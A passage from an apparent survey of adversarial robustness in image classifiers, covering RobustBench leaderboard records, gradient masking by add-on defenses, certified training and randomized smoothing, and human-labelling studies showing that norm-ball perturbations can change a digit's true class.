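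This is a sensible tradeoff, but it limits the leaderboard to defenses that a standard attack can evaluate. Diffusion-based purification, for example, can't enter in its usual form because it is randomized, whether or not some version of it works. This gives researchers who want a place on the leaderboard a reason to work on other kinds of defense.

### From 44% to 74%

The table lists models that set successive records on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 L∞ leaderboard, measured by best known robust accuracy. It leaves out a few short-lived records. In a network's name, the first number is its depth in layers and the second is its width multiplier.

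| Published | Training images added to CIFAR-10 | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 | none | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | none | WideResNet-34-10 | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2019 | extra photographs | WideResNet-28-10 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | extra photographs | WideResNet-70-16 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | extra photographs | WideResNet-70-16 | 92.23% | 66.56% |
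| 2023 | 50 million synthetic | WideResNet-70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2023 | 50 million synthetic | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | 300 million synthetic | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The first row is the MIT group's model, and the last is by Bartoldson and colleagues, whose record has lasted unusually long. In April 2026 the leaderboard had no model published after 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still lists the Bartoldson model as number one.

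Better training accounts for a large part of the gain. The top-ranked WideResNet-34-10 trained without added images, from 2022, scores 58.04%, 14 points above the MIT group's network of the same design. One of the changes behind this is TRADES, a 2019 method in the second row of the table. It trains the network on ordinary images and adds a penalty when the network's predictions for an image and its altered copy differ.

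Added images matter at least as much. In a 2020 paper, Gowal and colleagues trained the same large network with and without extra photographs. It scored 65.88% under AutoAttack with them and 57.20% without. All 37 models that score above 58.09% used added images, real or synthetic. One of them, a small 18-layer network trained on 100 million synthetic images, scores 58.50%, higher than every network on the leaderboard that trained on CIFAR-10 alone.

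This is probably because robustness learned on one set of images carries over poorly to others, as the MIT group had already seen. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) reports that under a single Auto-PGD attack, one of the 2023 record holders correctly classifies 93% of CIFAR-10 training images but only 74% of test images.

The quality of synthetic images also seems to matter. A WideResNet-28-10 trained with 100 million images from an earlier generator scores 63.38%, while one trained with 20 million from a newer diffusion model scores 67.31%. The two research groups may have differed in other ways, so the images may not account for the whole difference.

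Larger networks help too, but less. With the same 100 million synthetic images, scores under AutoAttack rise from 58.63% for the 18-layer network to 63.44% for a WideResNet-28-10 and 66.11% for a WideResNet-70-16. Without added images, the 2020 researchers gained only 0.34 points by moving from a WideResNet-34-20 to a WideResNet-70-16.

Nearly all the leading models still use adversarial training, the 2017 method, with more data, larger networks and a better loss. This became clear with the fixed test, since many of the more inventive defenses had seemed to do better only because their designers tested them with weaker attacks.

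### A record that AutoAttack could not check

One score in the AutoAttack column of the same leaderboard is higher than 73.71%. To get it, Amini and colleagues took a finished model from the leaderboard and added a small operation before each activation function. For each channel inside the network, they computed the mean μ and standard deviation σ of its values on the training set. The operation then replaces any value within ασ of the mean with the mean itself:

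$$a_{\text{out}} = \begin{cases} \mu & \text{if } |a_{\text{in}} - \mu| \le \alpha\sigma \\ a_{\text{in}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

They thought small variations around the mean carry little information about the class, but an attacker can exploit them. Adding the operation takes one pass through the training data and no retraining. It raised the AutoAttack score of Bartoldson and colleagues' model from 73.71% to 75.28%, and clean accuracy hardly changed.

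The operation is also flat around the mean, so no gradient passes through it there. Amini and colleagues acknowledged that it masks gradients, but they pointed to improvements under black-box attacks and reported that an adaptive attack lowered accuracy only slightly. RobustBench now lists a stronger result, from Auto-PGD combined with BPDA, the technique of substituting a usable gradient for a missing one. The same pattern appears for two other models with this operation, one of them on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard, and for a different add-on that inserts a neural differential equation into a finished model:

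| Add-on and original model | Original, best known | With add-on, AutoAttack | With add-on, best known |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MeanSparse, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, WideResNet-70-16 (CIFAR-100) | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Neural differential equation, WideResNet-70-16 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

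In every row, the add-on seems to help under AutoAttack, but a better-suited attack lowers the score below the original model's. Because all of these figures are upper bounds, they remove the evidence that the add-ons help without proving that the add-ons do harm. The automatic warning flagged the neural differential equation but none of the three MeanSparse models.

The 75.28% that Bunzel gives for the strongest CIFAR-10 model is the AutoAttack score from the first row. That model ranks second by best known accuracy.

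This problem is likely when designers know the standard attack in advance. They can keep trying ideas until one raises the AutoAttack score, and some ideas will do so by making AutoAttack less effective. Croce and colleagues expected this, so they ask outsiders to submit adaptive attacks. The top rankings therefore depend partly on the kind of expert work that AutoAttack was meant to replace.

### Curves that cross

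Even a perfect attack would give only one number per model if it used only one radius. For image i, let dᵢ be the size of the smallest change that causes an error, or zero if the model is wrong from the start. The robustness–perturbation curve gives robust accuracy at every radius:

$$\rho(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[d_i > \varepsilon]$$

It starts at clean accuracy and can only fall as ε grows.

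Suppose that we test two models on ten images, and that the smallest L∞ changes that cause errors, in brightness levels out of 255, are these:

- Model A: 0, 3, 9, 9, 9, 9, 10, 10, 11, 11
- Model B: 0, 5, 5, 6, 7, 13, 14, 15, 16, 18

| Radius | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4/255 | 80% | 90% |
| 8/255 | 80% | 50% |
| 12/255 | 0% | 50% |

At the standard radius, model A wins by 30 points, but model B wins at both of the others.

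In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) took 20 robust CIFAR-10 models and 10 ImageNet models, attacked 1,000 images for each, and ranked the models with AutoAttack at ten radii. Under L2, 17 of the CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places in the ranking. Under L∞, all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two.

These numbers probably exaggerate the problem for RobustBench. Only four of the 20 CIFAR-10 models were trained specifically for L2, so the L2 comparison mixes models trained for different purposes, whereas RobustBench ranks models under the threat model they were trained for. All ten ImageNet models were trained for L∞, but three of them are within one point of each other at the standard radius, or ten of the 1,000 images, so a small change can reorder them.

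Scionis and colleagues found only one pair of models whose L∞ curves cross above the standard radius. Most changes in the L∞ ranking must therefore occur at smaller radii, where the ranking increasingly reflects clean accuracy. A model that leads at 8/255 will probably still lead against a somewhat stronger L∞ attacker, but it may not be the best choice against a weaker one.

Still, the differences can be large enough to change which model looks best. At 8/255, the CIFAR-10 models by Cui and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues tie for first at 67.8%, ahead of Gowal and colleagues' model at 66.5%. Scionis and colleagues also score each model by the area under its whole curve, as a percentage of the area for a hypothetical model that does as well on each image as the best model in the group. By that measure, Gowal and colleagues' model comes first with 87.7%, and the other two score 83.8%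 and 83.7%.

This brings back the average-distance measure that Szegedy and colleagues used, scaled to the best models available. It avoids choosing a radius but gives equal weight to every radius up to the point where the imaginary model fails completely. Some of those radii may not matter to anyone, and at the largest ones the altered image may no longer clearly belong to its original class. The measure also still requires choosing a norm. Gowal and colleagues' model is first under L∞ but in the bottom half of the same 20 models under L0, L1 and L2.

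### Why keep one setting

The best argument for a fixed norm and radius is that it makes results comparable. The nine ICLR defenses used two norms, several radii and three datasets, so nobody could have ranked them from their papers. Even small departures from a common procedure can matter. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* leaves out FAB and tests on a quarter of the images to save computation, and its scores are about 0.5 points higher than RobustBench's for the same models. This difference is harmless within the paper, which tests every model the same way, but it is larger than the gap between fourth and fifth place on the leaderboard, so the paper's scores can't go directly into the ranking.

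Fixing the radius in advance also stops designers from choosing, after the fact, the one at which their model looks best.

The other argument is reproducibility. RobustBench's organizers run the evaluations themselves, and by 2021 they had put more than 80 models in a public collection that researchers can load with two lines of code. Before that, researchers tried most new attacks on the same two models per dataset, and Croce and colleagues suspected that some attacks had become specialized to those models. On the MIT group's CIFAR-10 model, the best attack beat the second best by only 0.03 points.

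The collection also made the criticism of the leaderboard possible. Scionis and colleagues took many of their models from it, and Bunzel's study of clean accuracy covers every adversarially trained model in it.

RobustBench could still rank models at 8/255 and publish the whole curve of accuracy against radius beside the score, as guidelines for robustness tests have long recommended. Computation is not much of an obstacle. AutoAttack makes up to about 6,700 passes through the network per image on the more robust L∞ models that Scionis and colleagues held back for testing. Their own attacks produce a whole curve with 4,000 passes, and at the standard L∞ radius their estimates are nearly as tight as AutoAttack's. But their attacks are all gradient-based, so the curves would be less trustworthy for a model with masked gradients.

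### The cost in clean accuracy

RobustBench shows clean accuracy but doesn't rank models by it. Bunzel used 186 models from four of the leaderboards to measure how much clean accuracy robust models lose. The gaps are averages, in percentage points.

| Leaderboard | Models | Average clean accuracy | Gap to the best ordinary model | Gap to an ordinary model of similar design |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
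| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 29.5 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 17.9 | 8.5 |

The gap to the best ordinary model overstates how much accuracy a model loses by being made robust, since the ordinary model may also have a better design. The last column is a fairer comparison, but Bunzel could find an exact match for only about half the models and used a related network for the rest. With exact matches only, the gap on CIFAR-100 shrinks to 14.0 points, and the others change by about half a point or less.

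The best recent CIFAR-10 models lose less clean accuracy. RobustBench includes one ordinary WideResNet-28-10 for comparison, which has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy. A robust network of the same design, by Cui and colleagues, has 92.16% clean and 67.73% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy is only 2.6 points lower, although it was trained with 20 million synthetic images, which may have helped its clean accuracy as well. Another entry combines a robust network with an ordinary one and reaches 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy. The loss is still large on harder datasets. The ten most robust CIFAR-100 models average 21 points lower clean accuracy than the best ordinary model.

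At the other extreme, designers trained a small network so that they could prove its robustness. Its clean accuracy is 44.73%, by far the lowest on the CIFAR-10 L∞ leaderboard. But its true robust accuracy is known almost exactly, because the proof guarantees at least 32.24% and AutoAttack shows that it is at most 32.64%. The network ranks 92nd out of 99, below many models whose true robustness could be well under their listed scores.

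### Worst case or average case

A single bad point in the ball makes an image count as a failure, even if the model is right everywhere else. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, rank models instead by probabilistic robustness, the chance that the model is right after a random change:

$$\text{PR}(x,\varepsilon) = \Pr_{\delta}\left[f(x+\delta) = y\right], \qquad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon$$

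The two measures can differ widely. For the linear classifier with w = (3, −4), an L∞ attacker with ε = 0.1 can lower the signed margin by 0.7, so the point with margin 0.6 isn't robust. But only changes in one corner of the square of allowed changes, about 1% of its area, lower the margin by more than 0.6, so a uniformly random change leaves the answer correct about 99% of the time. Across all five points in the earlier example, average-case accuracy is about 80%, the same as clean accuracy, while robust accuracy is 20%.

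Zhang, Wang and colleagues argue that many applications only need the risk of error to stay below an acceptable level. That is reasonable for a camera with a noisy sensor, but less so when an attacker chooses the changes, because the attacker will look for the rare ones that cause errors. Szegedy and colleagues' noise test had missed adversarial examples because random noise rarely produces such changes.

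Measuring the average case still requires choosing a norm and a radius, and also a distribution for the random changes.

PRBench compares 13 training methods, using 229 models on seven datasets. In most cases, adversarial training improved both average-case and worst-case robustness more than methods designed for the average case did. The average-case methods kept more clean accuracy and had a smaller gap between performance on training and test images, but they provided much less protection against a deliberate attacker.

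## A certified digit classifier checked against human labels

RobustBench and PRBench both score a model's answer on an altered image against the label of the original, which assumes that no allowed change alters the correct label. This assumption is harder to test with a model that has only withstood attacks, because its answers elsewhere in the norm ball are unknown. A certified model provably gives one answer throughout the ball, so if people see a different digit somewhere inside, the model must be wrong there.

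### Passing intervals through a network

The simplest kind of proof is interval bound propagation. It replaces each input with the range of values an attacker could give it, then works out the range of every unit in the network, layer by layer. If input i has a range with middle cᵢ and half-width rᵢ, a unit with weights w and bias b has the range

$$w\cdot c + b \ \pm\ \sum_i |w_i|\, r_i$$

and a ReLU then replaces anything negative with zero.

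An example network has two inputs and two ReLU units, h₁ = max(0, 3x₁ − 4x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂). The correct class beats the other class by h₂ − ½h₁. The input is (0.6, 0.4), and the attacker may change each value by up to 0.1.

1. The first input lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and the second between 0.3 and 0.5.
2. Before its ReLU, the first unit is 0.2 ± 0.7, so it lies between −0.5 and 0.9. After the ReLU, h₁ is between 0 and 0.9.
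3. The second unit is 1.0 ± 0.2, so h₂ is between 0.8 and 1.2.
4. The margin is at least 0.8 − 0.45 = 0.35.

Since 0.35 is positive, no allowed change can alter the answer. The proof doesn't depend on any particular attack, so it also covers attacks nobody has invented yet.

The true minimum is higher, 0.55, at the point (0.7, 0.3). The interval method gives a lower value because it pairs the lowest h₂ with the highest h₁, and no single input produces both. If the margin were h₂ − h₁, the method would give a lower bound of −0.1 and the proof would fail, even though the true minimum would be 0.1 and the answer would still be safe. In a classifier with ten classes, the method needs a positive lower bound on the margin over each of the nine wrong classes.

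Interval propagation takes about as much computation as running the network, but its bounds get looser with each layer. Li and colleagues note that this usually makes the proof fail on an ordinary network, so researchers train networks to be easy to verify.

### The model with 87% certified accuracy

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) used certified training on MNIST in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*. The MIT group had trained its networks on the worst points PGD could find, and the loss at those points is a lower bound on the true worst loss. Certified training instead computes an upper bound on the true worst loss and trains the network to reduce that bound, which the true worst loss cannot exceed.

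Intervals give a very loose upper bound at the start of training, and training on them alone often fails. Zhang and colleagues combined them with CROWN, a tighter method that encloses each ReLU between straight lines and so partly tracks how different units depend on the same inputs. They ran the intervals, which take less compute, forward through the network and CROWN backward from its output.

At an L∞ radius of 0.3, the resulting network either misclassified or could not be proved safe on 7.02% of test digits. This verified error rose to 12.06% at a radius of 0.4, compared with 15.01% for the best earlier method. Certified accuracy at 0.4 was therefore almost 88%, which later work usually rounds down to 87%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the same approach certified only about 33% of test images.

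These figures depend heavily on matching the proof method to the training. Zhang and colleagues trained a small MNIST network using interval bounds alone, then checked it at a perturbation radius of 0.4. Interval bounds left 16.76% of digits unproved, while CROWN, which normally gives tighter bounds, left 99.57% unproved. Both results are valid, but a low certified score can reflect the proof method more than the network.

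### Proofs from random noise

Intervals have not scaled to large photographs. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, took a different approach that works with any network. Their smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the image many times and returns the class that the network chooses most often. If the top class has probability at least p_A and every other class at most p_B, the answer cannot change within an L2 distance of

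$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is about 0.64. The classifier has to estimate the probabilities by sampling, so the guarantee carries a small, known chance of error. On ImageNet, one smoothed network had 67% clean accuracy and 49% certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 0.5.

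The L2 norm follows from the mathematics here. Altering the image by δ shifts every noisy copy by δ. In the worst case, the network has a flat decision boundary at right angles to δ, so the drop in the top class's probability depends only on the length of δ. Cohen and colleagues also prove that R is the largest radius the two probabilities can certify, because for any δ longer than R, some network with the same two probabilities would change its answer.

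### Why a proof needs an exact set

Interval propagation needs a lowest and a highest value for every input, and smoothing produces a distance, so neither can certify a classifier over "all the images a person would still call a 3". Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) argue in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* that nobody can define similarity of meaning formally enough for a proof. A second network could judge whether two images show the same thing, but an attacker might fool both networks at once, and then the proof would guarantee nothing.

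The set can be something other than a norm ball around the image. Rotations, for example, can be described exactly by an angle, and researchers have certified models against every angle up to a limit. But researchers have to define the set mathematically, and a norm ball is the easiest set to define.

Mangal and colleagues also spell out what a certificate promises about accuracy. Let F be the model, F\* the true labels and δ whatever change the attacker makes within the ball. Then

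$$\Pr[F(x+\delta)=F^*(x+\delta)] \;=\; \Pr[F(x+\delta)=F^*(x)] \;\ge\; \text{certified accuracy}$$

The inequality on the right follows from the proof. The equality on the left assumes that the true label never changes inside the ball.

### Digits that change while the answer stays

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) checked this assumption against human labels in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. Their colleagues included Carlini, who had helped break the defensive distillation method that another coauthor, Papernot, had helped design.

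A model can fail inside a norm ball in two ways. In a sensitivity-based adversarial example, the familiar kind, the model's prediction changes although the true label stays the same. In an invariance-based adversarial example, the true label changes to another class but the model's prediction does not. An altered image that no longer looks like any digit does not count as an invariance-based example.

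Tramèr and colleagues generated the altered digits without a classifier. For each of 100 random MNIST test images, a program searched the training set for a similar-looking digit of a different class, allowing small rotations, shifts and changes of size. It then moved every pixel of the test image toward that digit as far as the radius allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 random test images by hand, using an image editor that enforced the limit.

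A panel of 40 people labeled the results. Each person saw 100 digits, half of them unaltered. An altered image counted as a success if at least 70% of the people who labeled it agreed on a digit other than the original. Everyone gave the same answer on 98 of 100 unaltered digits, and more than 90% agreed on the other two.

| L∞ radius | Automated changes that succeeded | Manual changes that succeeded |
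| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The gap between 37% and 88% shows how much the program missed. Even the manual figures are only lower bounds on how often the ball contains a different digit, since a more skillful editor might have found more. The study was small. Forty people each labeled 50 altered images, which gave 2,000 labels for at least 350 images, so a typical altered image got only about five. The 88% is based on 50 manual images and could be off by ten points in either direction. Neither limitation is nearly large enough to make the assumption plausible at 0.4.

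Under L0, the program could also change a digit by altering a few pixels a lot. It succeeded on 55% of images, and these changes altered about 26 of the 784 pixels on average. In one case, changing 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5.

Tramèr and colleagues then ran the certified model on the images made at 0.4. It gave the automated images their original label 96% of the time, about what one would expect from its proof. But its labels matched the panel's on only about 60% of those images (the paper gives both 60% and 63%). On the manual images, they matched 12% of the time, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

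Those low scores follow almost directly from the certificate. If people relabel 88% of the images and the model provably keeps its old answer on nearly all of them, it can agree with people on only about 12%. The model behaves as Zhang and colleagues proved it would, but for most digits at this radius, keeping the old answer is wrong.

This can happen partly because pixel values only range from 0 to 1. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.4 can fade a white stroke from 1 to 0.6 and raise the black background beside it from 0 to 0.4, which leaves little contrast for a person to see. A network that only checks whether each pixel is above 0.5 would still get the same result as on the original image. The MIT group's MNIST network had learned thresholds of roughly this kind.

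Zhang and colleagues used a radius of 0.4, which is more ambitious than the usual 0.3. The larger radius only partly explains the mismatch with human labels, because people still relabeled about a quarter of the manual images at 0.3. Most MNIST scores at the standard radius therefore credit models for wrong answers on some images, although on far fewer than at 0.4.

### More robust, less like people

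A smaller radius might be enough to fix the certified model if it were an isolated case. Tramèr and colleagues tested other models on the images that had changed people's labels. The figures show how often each model's prediction matched the new label.

| Model | Images made at L∞ 0.3 | Images made at L∞ 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Undefended network | 33% | 51% |
| MIT group's method, trained at 0.3 | 0% | 16% |
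| Binary-ABS | 0% | 8% |

The MIT group never claimed robustness at 0.4, so the 16% does not refute its claims. Binary-ABS, a defense designed for MNIST, is a clearer case. Its designers had measured 60% robust accuracy at 0.4 by the usual definition, but its labels matched human labels on 8% of the images inside that ball. The undefended network also did poorly, though better than either defense.

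Tramèr and colleagues also trained a series of networks against PGD at radii from 0 to 0.4. The larger the training radius, the less the network agreed with people on the altered digits. Even networks trained at radii below 0.1 agreed with people less than the undefended network did. A network trained at 0.3 had 92% robust accuracy at 0.3 but only 7% at 0.4, so its resistance stopped near the training radius. Insensitivity to real changes in the digit extended further, and a network trained at 0.2 was too insensitive at 0.3 and beyond.

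Tramèr and colleagues attribute these networks' high accuracy on ordinary test digits to the tidiness of MNIST, in which every digit is centered and upright. Crude features can predict the label in such a dataset. For example, an 8 tends to have many pixels brighter than 0.5, and changing a nearly black or white pixel by up to 0.4 does not affect that count. The count has little to do with what makes a digit an 8, but a network that relies on it will be accurate on the test set and extremely stable.

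Training on randomly rotated and shifted digits makes some of these shortcuts less effective. Networks trained this way agreed with people more often, but those trained at large radii still did worse than an undefended network.

### Why no radius is right

Let ε\* be the size of the smallest change that turns an image into a different digit. If the radius is below ε\*, every image in the ball shows the same digit, but a model that is constant there may still be too sensitive to larger changes that people would ignore, such as sliding a 3 sideways, which alters far more than 20 pixels. If the radius is above ε\*, the ball includes images of other digits, such as the 5 that was 20 pixels away, so a model that is constant on it is too insensitive.

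The same thing happens with photographs. Tramèr and colleagues pasted a pineapple over the bird in an ImageNet picture of a goldfinch, a change with an L2 length of 19. They then added random noise of the same length to the original picture, and the noise was invisible. Any L2 radius that includes the noisy picture therefore also includes the one with the pineapple.

A better distance measure would avoid the problem if it put every image with the same label closer than any image with a different label. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building such a measure is as hard as building a perfect classifier. The proof runs in both directions:

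1. Suppose someone has the perfect distance. Keep one example of each digit and give any new image the label of the nearest example. The example from the right class is always nearest, so this simple rule never makes a mistake.
2. Suppose someone has a perfect classifier. Define the distance between two images as 0 if the classifier gives them the same label and 1 otherwise. This distance matches the true labels exactly.

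The lemma is correct, but it rules out only a distance that captures every harmless change and no harmful one. It does not rule out a ball small enough to contain only harmless changes, such as the 1/255 ball that Goodfellow and colleagues justified by the precision of digital images. Researchers can honestly certify robustness within such a ball, but this does not show robustness to every change people ignore.

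### People on CIFAR-10 at 8/255

Digits are an extreme case, because their standard radius is nearly ten times the one for CIFAR-10. At the CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255, most attacked photographs look normal. Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that changes of 25/255 can reliably fool people on CIFAR-10, but that is about three times the standard radius.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested people on images attacked at 8/255 itself. Their record-setting model withstood AutoAttack on 7,371 of 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team labeled the attacked version of each of the other 2,629 and marked their confidence as high or low. GPT-4, a language model that can read images, labeled the attacked versions too. The three people then labeled the original images.

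The reported average human accuracy on the 10,000 attacked images was 90.46%, but the three people labeled only 2,629 of them. The average was calculated by assuming that people would get all 7,371 easier images right. On the 2,629 they labeled, the three people averaged about 64%, and GPT-4 got 44%.

The assumption favors people, but probably only slightly, since the model got those images right. Other features of the study matter more. The three labelers were colleagues who knew the dataset well. The pictures are only 32 pixels wide, and people mislabeled more than a tenth of the hard ones even before the attack. AutoAttack optimized the changes to fool the model, so the 90% figure does not measure people's robust accuracy. An attacker targeting people would presumably do better, just as manual editing outperformed the program on MNIST.

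Bartoldson and colleagues classed an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four labelers, or one confident labeler, gave the original label. By this test, 727 of the 2,629 attacked images were invalid. In 39% of those, the model and most of the labelers agreed on a label other than the original, so the attack had apparently turned the image into a convincing picture of something else. RobustBench still counts these images as errors by the model.

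Excluding the 727 images raises the model's score from 73.71% to 79.49%. People could still recognize the images in the remaining 1,902 failures. So at 8/255, most of the errors the benchmark counts are real errors, which is not true of the certified digit classifier at 0.4.

Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted curves to hundreds of training runs and predicted that adversarial training would level off near 90%, even with unlimited computation and perfect synthetic images. They took the match between this prediction and the human figure as support for both. The match is suggestive, but the prediction is less precise than it looks. One of their two fits that allow for perfect data levels off at about 90%, but converting the other to accuracy in the same way gives about 87%.

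They published some of the images as an online quiz so other people could add to the estimate. Earlier work they cite found a similar effect with larger photographs. Small L2 changes fooled people more easily when researchers generated them by attacking a robust network. Attacks on a robust network apparently have to change features that people also use.

### What a certificate is worth

Mangal and colleagues defend certifying norm balls, a practice that the digit study might make seem pointless. They argue mainly that a better attack can lower the score of an uncertified defense at any time, but can't lower a certified accuracy. They regard resistance to small norm-bounded changes as a minimum requirement for safety-critical uses, and never claim that it is sufficient.

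They also argue that certification need not reduce accuracy. They show that if images of different classes are always at least 2ε apart, there exists a perfectly accurate function that is also robust at radius ε and easy to certify. The result does not provide a way to train such a function.

Their accuracy guarantee also requires the labels to stay constant around each image, and they call the conditions mild. Distances between images in a dataset can support the 2ε condition, but they can't show that the labels stay constant, because the altered digits that people relabeled were not in any dataset. The constant-label condition is reasonable for small radii but false for most MNIST digits at a radius of 0.4.

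In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) raise another objection to certificates, arguing that a certificate gives the distance to the nearest input with a different answer but does not show whether the current answer is right. A classifier that always outputs the same class with a probability of 0.75 would receive a certificate on every input. Test scores hide this problem because researchers know the correct labels, while a company running a deployed model does not.

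The wrong answer on an attacked image can also be certified. Suppose an image lies 0.3 from the decision boundary and an attacker moves it 0.5 straight across the boundary. It now lies 0.2 inside the wrong class, and a good proof method will certify the wrong answer to a radius of almost 0.2.

In partial reply, Mangal and colleagues say that a system can refuse to answer unless the certificate reaches a required radius. If that radius is 0.5 and no attacker can move an image by more than 0.5, the system will reject the image in the example, and any answer it gives will be the one it would have given to the original. Cullen and colleagues accept that the guarantee works against an attacker who keeps to the limit. The disagreement is over whether anyone running a system can count on attackers to do so, and the mathematics of certification can't determine that.

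A certificate in one norm can give little protection in another. An L2 certificate of radius 0.5 on a CIFAR-10 image covers every L∞ change only up to 0.5/√3072, or about 2.3 brightness levels out of 255. Cullen and colleagues add that publishing certificates can help attackers rule out places to search. They conclude that certified models may offer "security theater", because the word "guarantee" may lead users to drop other precautions.

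They consider the objection that partial protection is still better than none, and answer that overconfidence could cancel the benefit. This is a claim about how users behave, and they offer no measurements to support it. They make a stronger technical point, which is that a certificate should come with a warning that it does not guarantee the answer is correct.

### Robustness and the size of a class

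In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) study the mismatch between models and people by examining all the inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class, such as "cat", rather than changes near a real image. They sample these inputs by starting from random noise and adjusting it until the network is more than 90% confident in that class.

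One of their measures of the region's size is its number of effective dimensions. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances of the samples along each independent direction, it is

$$d = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

Three directions with variances 1, 1 and 0 give d = 2. For real CIFAR-10 photographs of one class, d is about 10. For the images an ordinary network assigns to that class, d is about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, and samples look like noise. Salvatore and colleagues argue that a region this large passes close to every image, so a small change can always move an image into the wrong class.

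The theory predicts that more robust networks should have smaller regions, and this held across 18 CIFAR-10 networks. d falls to about 250 in the most robust networks, and for a few classes with the smallest regions, the samples begin to look like horses, dogs or deer. The evidence doesn't establish that large regions cause adversarial examples, because it is a correlation across networks that differ in many ways and the supporting calculation uses idealized ellipsoids.

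Salvatore and colleagues also write that the changes fooling networks do not fool people, which is hard to reconcile with the 727 images that Bartoldson and colleagues found. The disagreement affects how to interpret the best models' remaining errors, but not the main trend.

Networks with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 have classes that look a little more like human ones, but training for robustness on MNIST made networks agree with people less. The difference in radius may explain part of this, since a ball of radius 8/255 around a photograph rarely contains an image of a different object, while a ball of radius 0.4 around a digit usually contains a different digit. It can't explain all of it, because MNIST networks trained at radii below 0.1 also agreed with people less than an undefended network did.

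## The 2017 digit classifier attacked outside its norm

A norm ball around a digit leaves out most of the changes that people ignore, such as a tilt or a mark in the corner. The MIT group's MNIST model is a good test of whether robustness inside the ball extends to these changes, because its score of about 88% at L∞ 0.3 held up so well.

The L∞ result guarantees little robustness to changes measured in L2. A change with an L2 length of at most 0.3 moves no pixel by more than 0.3, so the result also covers an L2 ball of radius 0.3, but researchers usually test MNIST models at L2 radii of 1.5 or 2.

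### Large changes to a few pixels

Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-Based Adversarial Examples*, called the MIT challenge's limit of 0.3 per pixel unrealistic and dropped it. Their attack adds an L1 penalty to Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack:

$$\min_{x'}\ c\,f(x') + \beta\,\|x'-x\|_1 + \|x'-x\|_2^2$$

The function f again measures how far the attack is from success. The squared L2 term barely penalizes a tiny change to a pixel, so an attack that uses it alone tends to change many pixels slightly. The L1 term penalizes such changes much more, so most pixels stay unchanged.

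Sharma and Chen didn't use the MIT model's weights. They built the images to fool three ordinary networks of the same design by a chosen margin, then tried them on the MIT model. These are their results on 1,000 test digits when any wrong answer counted, with distances averaged over the successful images:

| Attack | Success rate | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L1 and L2 penalties, margin 10 | 39.9% | 19.2 | 2.6 | 0.80 |
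| L1 and L2 penalties, margin 30 | 94.5% | 34.3 | 4.2 | 0.97 |
| L2 penalty only, margin 30 | 71.3% | 51.0 | 3.7 | 0.76 |
| PGD, ε = 0.8 | 99.9% | 270.5 | 13.3 | 0.80 |

The first and last rows have the same L∞ distance, but the total change in the last row is 14 times as large. Sharma and Chen print examples in which the PGD images are full of noise and the others look much cleaner. They conclude that L∞ alone is a poor measure of how altered an image looks.

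That conclusion seems right, but the table is weaker evidence that inconspicuous changes defeat the model. Sharma and Chen relied on their own judgment of the images rather than a panel's. Their attack succeeded 94.5% of the time with changes whose L2 length averaged 4.2. Mądry and colleagues had printed digits with changes of length at most 4 and remarked that people could misread those too.

A larger L∞ radius would not have helped the defenders. The most successful of these attacks change some pixels by almost 1, and any L∞ ball that allows this also contains a uniform gray image, from which no classifier can identify the original digit.

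### An L2 result that depended on the attack

The MIT group had also tested its model against L2 attacks. Under PGD, accuracy was still quite good at a radius of 4.5, and Mądry and colleagues wrote that the model "retains significant resistance" to L2 changes. Their graph implies that the median digit had to be changed by more than 5 before the model misclassified it.

In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) attacked the released model and lowered the median to 1.4. The drop came mainly from the Boundary Attack, which needs only the model's predicted labels. It starts with an image that the model misclassifies and moves toward the original in random steps, keeping a step only if the model still misclassifies the image.

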